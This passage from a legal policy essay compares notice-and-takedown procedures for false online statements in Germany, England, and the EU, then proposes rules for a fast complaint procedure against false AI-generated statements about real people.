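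Fake reviews are common. According to PPC Land, Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews worldwide in 2025 for violating its policies, about 22% of all review activity on Maps. Some German complaints must concern fakes that Google's filters missed. The marketing manager of the Hotel Palace Berlin told the German press agency dpa that the hotel only reported spam, fake reviews, demonstrably untrue claims and reviews by people who had not stayed there. Other businesses said that they left fair criticism alone, and some kept bad reviews to avoid looking as if they had something to hide. These accounts may not be representative, because businesses that delete honest criticism are unlikely to admit it to a reporter.

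The error rate can't be worked out from appeals either. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 1,301,179 of its Maps decisions on appeal and upheld 814,957, a reversal rate of about three in five. But those appeals concern every kind of moderation on Maps, including reviews that Google's own filters blocked, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Reviewers who did not appeal include people who invented a visit, tourists who threw away the receipt and customers who never opened the message.

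To find out how many removals were wrongful, someone would have to take a random sample of removed reviews, ask the reviewers for proof and compare it with the businesses' records, much as researchers checked a sample of copyright notices by hand. Nobody appears to have done this, so the 1.6 million is only an upper limit on wrongful removals, and the true number could be much lower. Even if three quarters of the reviews were fake, Germany would have lost about 400,000 genuine ones in a year.

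The loss also affects people who never read individual reviews. PPC Land describes a fried chicken restaurant with an average of 4.7 stars from 3,270 reviews and more than 250 removals in the previous year. If 250 one-star reviews had been removed, restoring them would lower the average to about 4.4. The removed reviews may have been fake, so 4.7 could still be the fairer figure. PPC Land also reports that Google's AI system Gemini increasingly draws on these business profiles for its answers. A complaint to Maps may therefore change Gemini's answers about a restaurant.

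### A count of removals on the business's own profile

In April 2026 Google began showing users how many reviews a German business had got removed. The notice appears on the business's profile and gives a range, from a single review to "over 250". It covers the past 365 days and leaves out reviews that Google has restored on appeal. Google says the notice does not affect a business's ranking.

In July dpa published results from a sample of more than 3,700 restaurants and hotels. Almost one in three businesses in Berlin, Cologne and Frankfurt had such a notice, compared with about one in four in Munich and Nuremberg and roughly 15% in Dresden and Magdeburg. About half of the businesses with a notice had lost between one and 20 reviews, and another 20% had lost between 21 and 50. A typical business with a notice had therefore lost around 20 reviews in a year, but the minority that lost 100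 or more probably account for a large share of the total.

Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Hinweis auf entfernte Bewertungen* that two businesses went to court over the notices and lost. One, a law firm, had complained about three reviews by people who it said had never been clients. Its profile then displayed a notice that two to five reviews had been removed after defamation complaints. The published decision does not name the platform, but the help page it quotes matches Google's. The firm objected that readers would think its clients had insulted it, or that it was suppressing honest criticism. On 21 September 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Munich rejected this because the firm had complained, the platform had removed the reviews, and the neutral wording did not criticise the firm for complaining. The court said the firm had to accept that some readers might draw an unfavourable conclusion.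 The court in Cologne had reached the same result in June for a doctor's practice with six to ten removals. Both decisions came in urgent proceedings.

Complaining is still free, but the public notice of removed reviews can now hurt a business. Pfitzer, a lawyer who advises businesses, tells them to consider whether one critical but genuine review does more damage than the notice. The notice is a sensible deterrent because it affects the party that decides whether to complain. But it treats a victim of fake reviews the same as a business that gets true ones removed, and it deters businesses with the most removals less, since a restaurant already listed at "over 250" can remove another hundred without changing its notice. The notice also doesn't restore the reviews, so a reader who sees that 30 are gone can't tell whether they were about rude waiters or food poisoning.

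### Five days to answer in England

Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, gives website operators a defence when someone sues them over a statement that a user posted. The operator loses the defence if the claimant cannot identify the author and has sent a proper notice of complaint, but the operator has not followed the steps set out in regulations. The operator also loses it by acting with malice.

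The complainant has to quote the statement, say where it is, explain why it is defamatory and state which parts are factually wrong or are opinions without factual support. No evidence is necessary. The complainant must also confirm that they do not know enough about the author to sue. If the notice is incomplete, the operator has 48 hours to tell the complainant what a valid notice needs. Otherwise the procedure runs as follows:

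| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The operator sends the complaint to the author, or removes the statement if it has no way of contacting them | 48 hours |
| The author replies | Midnight at the end of the fifth day after the operator wrote |
| If the author has not replied, the operator removes the statement | A further 48 hours |
| If the author objects to removal, the operator tells the complainant and leaves the statement up | 48 hours after the reply |

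The 48-hour periods exclude weekends and public holidays, so an unanswered complaint leads to removal in roughly a week and a half. An author who wants to keep the statement up must give the operator a full name and postal address, but does not have to prove that the statement is true. If the author does not agree to share these details with the complainant, the operator withholds them, and the complainant needs a court order to find out whom to sue. This is safer for the author than an American copyright counter-notice, which passes the user's address to the complainant.

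The regulations also require an operator to remove a statement within 48 hours of a complaint, without asking the author, if the operator has already removed the same or substantially the same statement by that author twice after complaints. This rule assumes that somebody keeps posting the statement on purpose.

Operators do not have to count or publish the notices they receive, so England has no figures comparable to the German ones. Few reported judgments depend on the defence. It plays a modest role because an operator that deletes a statement after a complaint is normally safe under the older rules that protect hosts. Following section 5 helps only an operator that wants to keep a disputed statement online. Section 10 of the same Act also prevents most claims against anyone other than the author, editor or publisher when the claimant could reasonably sue one of those instead. When Scotland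 reformed its defamation law in 2021, it protected most intermediaries directly and did not copy the English procedure.

The design still deserves attention because it lets an author keep a true statement up at little cost and without a lawyer. A customer who saw rats in a restaurant's kitchen, but paid in cash and took no photograph, would probably lose a dispute over a German review if the restaurant denied the visit. In England the same customer could keep the review online by replying within five days and giving a name and address, though a liar could do the same. The restaurant would then have to sue, with the usual costs and delays of a defamation claim.

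Section 5 offers AI providers little, because the defence is only for operators that did not post the statement themselves, and no user has posted the words of an AI answer. If a court did allow a provider to use the procedure, the provider would have no poster to contact, so every complaint would end in removal.

### Proving that an article is manifestly wrong

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to delist a page, which means removing the link from the results for their name. The page stays online and other searches can still find it. Most requests concern information that is old or no longer relevant. In December 2022 the court decided in *TU and RE v Google* (case C-460/20) what should happen if the person claims the page is false.

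TU held senior positions and stakes in several financial companies, and RE was his partner. In 2015 a website published articles criticising the companies' investment model. One included photographs of TU in a luxury car, in a helicopter and in front of a plane. The site presented itself as campaigning against fraud, but other publications accused its operator of publishing damaging reports and then offering to remove them for money. TU and RE asked Google to delist the articles, which they said contained false claims, and to stop showing the photographs as thumbnails in image searches. Google refused, partly because it could not tell whether the claims were true.

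The German courts thought the couple should first try to get a court order against the website. The Court of Justice disagreed, because this could take years. It held that a person asking for delisting must prove that the information, or at least a part of it that is not minor in relation to the whole, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find in the circumstances, and do not need a judgment against the publisher.

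The search engine must consider everything it has been given, but does not have to investigate or arrange an exchange of arguments with the publisher. It must delist the page if the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious. Otherwise, it may refuse until the person obtains a court decision. A person it turns down can go to the data protection regulator or to court. If they do and tell the search engine, it must warn users that the accuracy of the page is in dispute.

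When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice refused in May 2023 to order the articles delisted because the couple had not shown them to be manifestly inaccurate. The couple did win the removal of the photographs from the preview images, where they appeared without the text that might have justified publishing them.

A person with a clean criminal record can meet the test against an article that calls them a convicted murderer, because an official certificate would disprove the claim. Someone falsely accused of running a dubious business would usually fail, because there is seldom a document that settles the question. The test therefore protects true statements well but corrects only falsehoods that a document can disprove. Companies cannot use it because, like the right to rectification, it is part of data protection law.

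Google's count of delisting requests does not show how often such claims succeed. The 3.2 million requests that Zhang and colleagues cite were individual web addresses submitted in the first five years after the 2014 ruling. Google's own researchers reported in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) that 1,000 requesters were responsible for 16% of them, and Google refused more than half of the total. Those figures mix false accusations with old addresses, embarrassing photographs and accurate reports of crimes, and they predate the ruling on inaccuracy. Still, the refusal rate contrasts sharply with Google's handling of German reviews, where it accepts nearly every complaint.

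Google has more reason to resist complaints about search results than complaints about German reviews. The delisting rules allow it to refuse if the evidence is not good enough, and a wrong refusal usually leads to nothing worse than an order to delist. For German reviews, the court has told Google to treat an unanswered complaint as justified, so resisting only brings the risk of a lawsuit.

### Who proves, who defends and what silence means

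| Procedure | What the complainant must supply | Who defends the statement | What happens if nobody defends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reviews | A denial that the reviewer was a customer | The reviewer, with proof of the visit | Deletion |
| Section 5 (England and Wales) | An explanation of what is wrong | The author, who must give a name and address | Deletion |
| Delisting for inaccuracy (EU) | Evidence of manifest inaccuracy | Nobody has to be asked | The link stays unless the evidence is sufficient |

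Deleting statements that their authors don't defend is reasonable if silence is a good sign that a statement is false. Suppose a host receives 1,000 complaints, half about false reviews and half about true ones, and nine in ten authors of false reviews don't answer. If every author of a true review replied with proof, the host would remove 450 false reviews and no true ones. If only one in five did, it would also remove 400 true ones. An author's silence would then be almost no help in judging whether a review was true. Neither the German nor the English procedure checks how many honest authors reply.

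An author who has written one sentence about a restaurant has little reason to search for a receipt to defend it. A newspaper has more reason to defend an article, but the delisting procedure does not require anyone to ask it. The newspaper's silence does no harm under that procedure because the complainant's evidence must be strong enough on its own. A fraudster who wants to hide a real conviction could succeed under the German and English rules whenever the author fails to answer, but the delisting test would require convincing evidence that the conviction never happened. He might forge that evidence, and the search engine has no duty to ask the newspaper, the one party that would probably recognise the forgery.

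## Does review by an outside body correct a company's mistakes?

If Google removes a customer's restaurant review in Germany, the customer can appeal to Google, which then reviews its own decision. The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, also lets the customer take the dispute to an independent body at little or no cost. One of the busiest of these bodies disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. But platforms do not have to follow the decisions, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mostly does not. People ChatGPT describes falsely can hardly use these bodies, because the right to outside review covers material that users post, not text that an AI system writes.

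### Notice, complaint and outside review

Article 16 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires every company that hosts users' material to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The report should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact online location and include the sender's name and email address. The host must confirm receipt, decide promptly and carefully, and tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it. The Act sets no deadline in days. If a report makes the illegality plain without detailed legal analysis, a host that leaves the material up risks losing its protection from liability.

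Article 20 applies only to online platforms, meaning hosts that make users' material available to the public, such as Facebook or Google Maps. They must offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after each decision. The person who posted the material can complain if the platform removes it, and the person who reported it can complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be fully automated.

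Under Article 21, either person can then choose an out-of-court settlement body to review the platform's decision. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years and can revoke the certificate. The body must be independent of both sides, and its members' pay must not depend on the outcome. It has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must cooperate in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement. The user can still go to court at any time.

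Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. A platform that loses pays the outside body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, and one that wins cannot recover its costs unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies, which cover different languages, platforms and subjects. The customer with the missing restaurant review could try Platform Control, a German body that covers Google Maps. An Austrian body accepts disputes over unlawful statements, but only in German, and a Hungarian body accepts every kind of dispute, but only in Hungarian.

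### Ten thousand decisions, most of them without a review

Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish regulator certified, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed material and checks whether the decision was consistent with the platform's rules. It does not decide whether material is illegal. Somebody who thinks a Facebook post about them is defamatory would therefore have to argue that it breaks one of Facebook's rules, such as the rule on harassment.

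Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its roughly 10,200 decisions took 65 days on average, about as long as a domain name case and about half as long as the Munich publishers waited for their injunction.

In 72% of those decisions, nobody reviewed the case. If a platform does not send the material within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default. It does so without assessing the case, and the platform can ignore the decision. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week. In a domain name dispute, a panelist still examines the complaint after a default, and the winner gets the name.

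Most of the defaults were in disputes about account suspensions. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind and got the material it needed in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent only the user's profile description. Defaults were also common in disputes about individual posts, making up a little under half of the decisions, judging by the centre's rounded figures.

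The centre reviewed the material in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%:

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left reported material up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's material | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

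Users won less often in the disputes most similar to those over false statements about a person. When a platform had left up material reported as misinformation, the centre overturned the decision in 96 of 310 cases (31%). It did so in 29 of 79 harassment and bullying cases (37%), compared with 70% of hate speech cases. Platforms' rules may forbid only some kinds of false claim, and a reviewer can recognise a racial slur more easily than a lie about a stranger's past.

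### Why 59% is not the platforms' error rate

An outside body can overturn most of the decisions it reviews even if the platform is rarely wrong, because users choose which decisions to dispute, and people who believe they have been wronged are much more likely to bring a dispute. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2%, or 20,000, wrong. If one in 20 of the people affected by those mistakes goes to an outside body, it receives 1,000 justified disputes. If one in 1,400 of the others does so too, it receives 700 unjustified ones. A body that made no mistakes would then overturn 1,000 of 1,700 decisions, or 59%.

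Campaign groups also raise the figure. Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases the Appeals Centre reviewed, over a third of the total. The centre overturned 68% of the decisions they disputed. Without those cases, the overall rate would be about 54%. The groups look for posts they think the platforms should have removed, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary moderation.

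The overturn rate shows that the platforms' own complaint systems leave many mistakes uncorrected. If the centre judged correctly, the platforms got at least 1,714 decisions wrong.

Few disputes go to an outside body, according to European Commission figures. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in the same period and overturned 52% of the decisions in resolved disputes. The Commission's count of outside cases is hard to reconcile with the Appeals Centre's 10,200 decisions in a single year, and may leave out defaults or cover fewer months. Even by the Appeals Centre's figure, internal appeals have corrected thousands of times more decisions than outside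 review has.

The internal reversals can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because users also chose those cases and a platform may sometimes reverse correct decisions. But the reversals suggest that free review catches many mistakes, even when the company that made them does the review.

### Decisions that platforms can ignore

In December 2025 a Czech photographer asked the Appeals Centre to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The centre also sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases, but it knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. After a Champions League match in March 2026, it overturned Meta's decisions on all 20 racist comments it had reviewed so far, but several of the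 comments stayed online.

User Rights, a body in Berlin, has better records of what happens after its recommendations. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 64.9% of cases ended in line with the body's recommendation, with nearly 90% doing so at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells content moderation software and advice, so all have an interest in the system's success. The low figures for Meta are still credible because they do not make User Rights look effective.

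Before User Rights decides a case, it sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. The most encouraging result is that platforms corrected their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An outside body can therefore help just by getting someone at the company to read the complaint.

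### Who pays, who chooses and who agrees with whom

Platforms can fairly object to the cost, because they normally pay for the procedure and a user who brings a weak case risks nothing unless they are obviously acting in bad faith. Many cases are also inadmissible. User Rights rejected on that ground 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21.

The user's free choice of body raises the same problem as the complainant's choice of centre in domain name disputes. A body that often rules for users could attract more cases and so collect more fees. The platform pays these fees, whereas in a domain name case the complainant pays the centre it chooses. The Act weakens the incentive to favour users by capping fees at the body's costs and banning pay that depends on the outcome, but a body still needs cases to stay in business.

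The bodies' results also differ. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review, compared with 59% of reviewed cases at the Appeals Centre. The two bodies handle different platforms and disputes, so this does not prove that one is more lenient. But Article 21 provides no common appeal to align their standards, and none of the published figures come from giving the same cases to two bodies.

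According to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, YouTube said in October 2025 that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun to send material. The Austrian body blamed the platforms' complicated registration process for poor cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

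Thomas Hughes, the Appeals Centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the decisions matter even though they are not binding, because they make platforms reconsider and together reveal patterns in what platforms get wrong. The Act gives this argument some support. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and Article 35 lists carrying out the bodies' decisions as one way to do so. Eder and colleagues add that platforms can use the decisions to improve their moderation and so face fewer disputes. Both arguments concern the system as a whole and offer little to a person who wins a decision that the platform does not carry out.

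### Does the Act cover an AI answer?

Article 16 applies to hosting, which the Act defines as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. A user who asks ChatGPT about Holmen, the Norwegian whom it called a murderer, provides only the question. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that the definition therefore leaves out AI models. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, want the Act to cover ChatGPT as fully as possible, but accept that its answers are not hosted content. They argue that OpenAI does host the questions users type and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files.

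Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms that make users' material available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse think that public custom GPTs meet this condition and that ordinary conversations do not, even when a user shares one through a link. If someone built a public GPT with instructions that falsely called a businessman a fraudster, the businessman could probably report it, complain about OpenAI's response and go to an outside body, but he could not do this if ChatGPT invented the accusation itself.

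The Munich court refused to treat Google as a host of its AI summaries because Google's system had written them. By the same reasoning, the complaint rights that come with hosting do not apply. This helped the publishers, who could afford a lawyer and won an injunction. Someone who cannot afford to sue might have been better off with a free complaint and an outside review, even if the company could ignore the result.

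Where a false statement appears can therefore matter more than its content. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms and ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which put them under the Act's strictest rules, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). A person whom a Reddit user falsely accuses of a crime can use all three kinds of complaint. If the Reddit user copied the accusation from ChatGPT, the person can get the post reviewed but not the ChatGPT answer.

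### What ChatGPT's designation adds

The Digital Services Act lets the Commission designate a search engine as very large once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

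From January 2027, the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess the risks that ChatGPT creates in the EU at least once a year, take reasonable measures against them and pay for an independent annual audit. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and the protection of personal data. False accusations could fall under both, although the Act does not mention them. Measures can include handling reports faster and better, so the Commission could press OpenAI to improve its complaints procedure for everyone.

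None of this gives a misdescribed person a right of their own. The new duties concern risks to society as a whole, and the auditor does not decide individual complaints. Articles 20 and 21 still apply only to online platforms, so outside review of ChatGPT's answers is no more available than before. It is disputed whether Article 16 applies to search engines, because the Act does not specify whether a search engine is a host. Lorente and Gardhouse support the argument that it is one, but that argument relies on the storage of users' queries, so it would not clearly cover the answers.

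It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations involve no web search. They suggest that the chat function could still fall under the risk assessment as a "related system". If it does not, coverage could depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering, a choice often made automatically. Two people could then ask about the same man and receive the same false accusation, but only one of the answers would be subject to the new duties.

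Nobody knows how often AI systems make false statements about real people. No complaint can solve that problem, but the designation could help. Researchers approved by the regulators will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study how Google's AI Overviews affect news sites. A similar study of false accusations would need records of users' conversations, which raise privacy problems.

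OpenAI has a web form for reporting illegal content under Article 16 of the EU Digital Services Act, and its 2025 report under the Act covers ChatGPT's conversations as well as its search function. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes an internal complaints process only for "certain moderation decisions". The appeals process in OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* is for users whose own content or activity OpenAI has acted against. Brian Hood could fill in the form, but neither document offers him an appeal if OpenAI rejects his report.

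The form may not produce an answer either. The campaign group CCDH used the account of an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin to report harmful content and received no response to 19 of its 20 reports, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and concerned subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, so reports of false statements may fare differently. The annual audit has to cover Article 16 along with the Act's other duties, so OpenAI's first auditor will have to judge whether the company owes a reply to people who submit reports.

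## What rules would a fast procedure for AI answers need?

People can get an outside review of what a Facebook user posts about them, but not of what an AI system writes, so a fast procedure for AI answers would need its own rules. Most of these could come from domain name arbitration, takedown law and the European complaint procedures, but the rule for cases where the provider doesn't respond could not. Domain name panels, German courts and American takedown law all tend to favor the complainant when no one defends the disputed material, and an AI provider will often find it cheapest not to defend an answer, whether it is true or false.

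### Which disputes, and what proof

Lemley and Reese (2005), in *A Quick and Inexpensive System for Resolving Peer-to-Peer Copyright Disputes*, proposed copying the UDRP for people who illegally shared music and films online. An administrative judge in the US Copyright Office would decide the cases. Copyright owners could use the procedure only against someone who had uploaded at least 50 works within 30 days, because an innocent explanation becomes less likely as the number of uploads grows. If the accused person had evidence of a real defence, such as mistaken identity, the judge would dismiss the claim and leave it to a court. A bare denial would not be enough, since otherwise every defendant would make one. The judge would also have to refuse some kinds of case automatically, including those about files shared together with substantial criticism of them.

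A procedure for AI answers could be just as narrow, covering only statements that a document can prove or disprove, such as claims about a conviction, a professional ban, a bankruptcy or a death, and answers that their own sources do not support. The Munich publishers could have used it, because none of the pages linked from Google's summary connected them with the dubious companies. This would exclude many statements that damage firms, since no document can settle whether a builder is unreliable, but a reviewer with two weeks and no witnesses could only guess whether those were true.

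Existing procedures put the burden of proof on different parties. In Germany, a customer must show that he ate the meal he reviewed, while someone who wants Google to delist an article must show that it is manifestly wrong. For AI answers, it makes sense to first require the provider, which made the statement, to name a source. If it has none, the complaint would succeed, and Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, would not have to prove anything. If a court or newspaper has published the claim, the complainant would have to show clearly that the source is wrong or concerns somebody else. This would stop a fraudster from removing a reported conviction just by denying it.

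This rule would remove some true statements because the provider cannot trace where its model learned them. Losing them matters less than relying on bad sources, since readers could not have checked them either. A web page that quotes an earlier chatbot's mistake should not count as a source, and neither should an anonymous page set up to attack a rival, so the reviewer would have to find out who first made the claim and on what basis.

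### Deadlines, silence and the choice of reviewer

Short deadlines would suit AI answers even better than domain names, because the provider already has the system and its sources and can compare them without asking anyone. *Are We Asking Too Much from Defamation Law?* (Laidlaw, 2017) describes a study of the dispute system at eBay and PayPal, which found that users who had been through it used the site more afterwards, whether they had won or lost, unless the dispute took longer than six weeks. Someone whom a chatbot has called a criminal has more at stake than an unhappy buyer, so six weeks is probably an upper limit.

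The default rule used in domain-name disputes would not work for AI answers. A domain owner who ignores a complaint loses the name, so honest owners have a reason to answer. An AI provider that ignored a complaint would lose only one sentence about a stranger, and would save the cost of checking it. Providers that don't respond should therefore pay a fine, and the reviewer should still check the statement against any available sources. Otherwise the procedure could end up like the EU's outside reviews of social media decisions, many of which are decided by default without anyone examining the case.

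Neither side should choose the reviewer. In domain name cases the complainant picks the dispute centre, and Adjibi and colleagues found signs that some law firms choose centres they expect to favour their side. Assigning reviewers at random would prevent that. Reviewers would also need the right knowledge. Most of the people Laidlaw asked about a defamation tribunal welcomed the idea, provided its adjudicators knew both defamation law and the internet.

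Domain name complainants pay the whole fee, which deters frivolous complaints but also excludes people with little money. Free filing, as for credit reports, attracts agencies that complain in bulk, and a chatbot can now write their letters. A deposit could be a compromise. Lemley and Reese cite a 2002 proposal by Orion Armon that UDRP complainants post a small bond, which would go to the domain owner if the complaint was in bad faith. For AI answers, the provider could pay for the procedure and the complainant could deposit, say, $50, with an exemption for anyone who cannot afford it.

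Existing penalties for dishonest complaints have little effect. A finding of reverse domain name hijacking carries no fine, and American copyright law relies on victims to sue. According to *Safe Harbors Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (Scott 2012), the first complainant a court held liable was the voting machine maker Diebold, in September 2004, almost six years after Congress passed the act. An AI procedure could impose the penalty itself by keeping the deposit and refusing further complaints from the same person or agency for some months. It should do this only for dishonesty, since people can honestly misread a document.

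A fast procedure for AI answers should keep the UDRP's right to go to court. The UDRP has no internal appeal, which Lemley and Reese count among its faults, so a losing party must sue to challenge a decision. Under an AI procedure, a newspaper should also be able to challenge a decision that suppresses an answer based on its accurate report, because it may be the only party that wants to.

Publishing the decisions is harder. Laidlaw wants a defamation tribunal to do so because American studies from the 1980s found that people sue mainly to restore their reputations and seldom for money. A public decision corrects the record, and the winner can show it to others. But a decision about Holmen would put the word "murderer" next to his name on another web page, for search engines to index and later models to train on. The complainant should therefore decide whether the decision names them. The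 procedure could still publish the type of accusation, the source, the outcome and the dates in a fixed format. Domain name centres have no such format, which makes their decisions hard to study.

### Nobody has a reason to defend the answer

The owner of a domain name can defend it, and a customer can contest the removal of a review, but only the provider can defend an AI answer. Suppose an employee needs an hour to check whether a builder really has a fraud conviction, and a minute to add an instruction not to mention it. The provider gains nothing from checking unless it expects somebody to notice that a true statement was removed. A homeowner who would have wanted to know about the conviction never learns that the answer existed.

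This problem is smaller for celebrities and leading politicians, because users would notice the gap and OpenAI says it may refuse to remove accurate information about them. It is greatest for people who matter to a few hundred others, such as a landlord, a doctor or a local builder.

If the answer relies on a newspaper article, the provider could forward the complaint to the newspaper and give it a week to respond. The newspaper may still have the reporter's notes and the court papers, and its reputation depends on the report being true. It might also recognise a forged certificate that would fool the reviewer. This helps only if the answer has a source and the publisher still exists. A local paper with three reporters may never reply, so silence should not count for or against the complaint. Forwarding the complaint also reveals that the person wants the story gone, and the newspaper may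 write about that.

Another safeguard is a public log. The Lumen archive let a researcher spot the backdated copyright notices, a pattern that nobody could have seen in a single notice. A log of accepted AI complaints could expose an agency that files hundreds of them in the same wording. The log would have to omit names to avoid publishing the accusations again, so a journalist could not use it to look up a particular builder, but approved researchers could see the full entries.

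The procedure could also pay an opponent to argue that the statement is true, by searching court records, calling the cited publisher and pointing out gaps in the complaint. That would be too expensive for every case, so only some cases could have one. John McCain's presidential campaign asked for similar special treatment in 2008, after YouTube had taken down its commercials. In a letter cited by the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer, it urged YouTube to give a full legal review to takedown notices against candidates' videos. YouTube replied that it was an intermediary and would not play favourites. An AI provider cannot call itself an intermediary for its own answers, but the objection about favouritism is sound. It would be fairer to assign opponents according to how people use the information, starting with statements about somebody's work with patients, children or other people's money.

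An opponent can act only on complaints that reach the outside reviewer, and a provider that accepts a complaint immediately has no reason to pass it on. An independent auditor could check a random sample of accepted complaints each month. The provider would pay a fine if it had suppressed statements that its own sources supported. A law that fined providers only for leaving false statements up would make over-removal worse.

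### What others have proposed

Most published proposals concern statements by users, and they only partly fit AI answers. Lemley (2007), in *Rationalizing Internet Safe Harbors*, called the American rules for online companies a confusing and illogical patchwork because a company may have complete immunity from one kind of claim and none from another. He wanted a single rule modelled on trademark law. Goldman (2007), in *Lemley on Online Safe Harbors*, identifies the model as the rule for innocent printers and publishers, under which courts can order them to stop infringing but cannot award damages against them.

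Under such a rule, an AI provider would have to stop a false statement but would owe nothing for errors it did not know about. This would remove much of the fear that makes hosts delete everything, but someone who lost a job over a false answer would get no compensation. The trademark rule is also meant for companies that pass on other people's material, whereas an AI provider's system writes its own. Writing later about AI with Henderson and colleagues, Lemley opposed both broad immunity and broad liability and wanted the law to encourage specific technical safeguards.

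Lemley and Reese's proposal adds the quick decision that a safe harbour lacks. They saw two obstacles to using the UDRP outside domain names. ICANN can enforce decisions because it ultimately controls the names, and it binds every owner through contracts, but nobody has that kind of control over people who share files. Both obstacles are smaller for AI answers. The provider runs the system that produces the statement, even if its fixes are imperfect, and a few companies run the most widely used systems, so a few agreements or one statute could bind them.

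In 2023, Hacker and colleagues proposed that the EU extend the Digital Services Act's notice procedure and trusted flaggers to large AI models. Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports platforms must treat as a priority. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) also says that reducing the risks of AI answers will probably depend in part on them. Flaggers could help people who don't know how to write a complaint, but they can't search AI answers for illegal material as they can public posts, because the answers are private. The title of a study of these organisations, *There is literally zero funding* (2026), suggests that they are also short of money. Because flaggers take the complainant's side, somebody else would still need to defend true statements.

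*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues against requiring a notice procedure for chatbots. Takedown makes sense in copyright because infringing copies are public, the evidence is fairly objective and removal is affordable. But chatbot answers reach one user at a time, people disagree about which answers are bad, and companies would have to spend a lot of time curating data and retraining models. The paper predicts that competition will push companies to deal with bad answers instead, because dissatisfied users can easily switch to another chatbot.

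These objections are strong against a general right to complain about bad answers, but weaker when an answer falsely accuses an identifiable person. A single private answer can keep someone from getting a job, and an employer with ten other applicants has little reason to check it. Whether a court convicted someone is a matter of fact, and providers can try to block a single claim without retraining the model. Competition mainly protects the people who use a chatbot. Someone the chatbot misdescribes may never have used it, and so cannot punish the provider by switching.

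Laidlaw, a law professor at Calgary, proposed an online defamation tribunal for Ontario with four phases. Software would first help people work out whether they had a claim and then help the two sides negotiate. eBay has reported that software settled 85% of its disputes. If the two sides still disagreed, a human would help them negotiate, and finally an adjudicator would issue a decision with the force of a court order. Laidlaw's main example is a woman who implied on Facebook that her neighbour, a music teacher, was a paedophile. There the author is easy to identify, and a retraction or apology can mean a great deal. A person misdescribed by an AI has no such relationship with its provider and little to negotiate about, so adjudication would be the most useful phase.

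Laidlaw would let the complainant choose between the tribunal and a court, and bind the defendant to that choice. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, another model in the paper, goes further, because its decision becomes binding if the customer accepts it. That works for a dispute over a bank charge, which matters little to anyone else. With AI answers, a complainant who lost could try again in court, but readers could not challenge a decision that removed a true statement.

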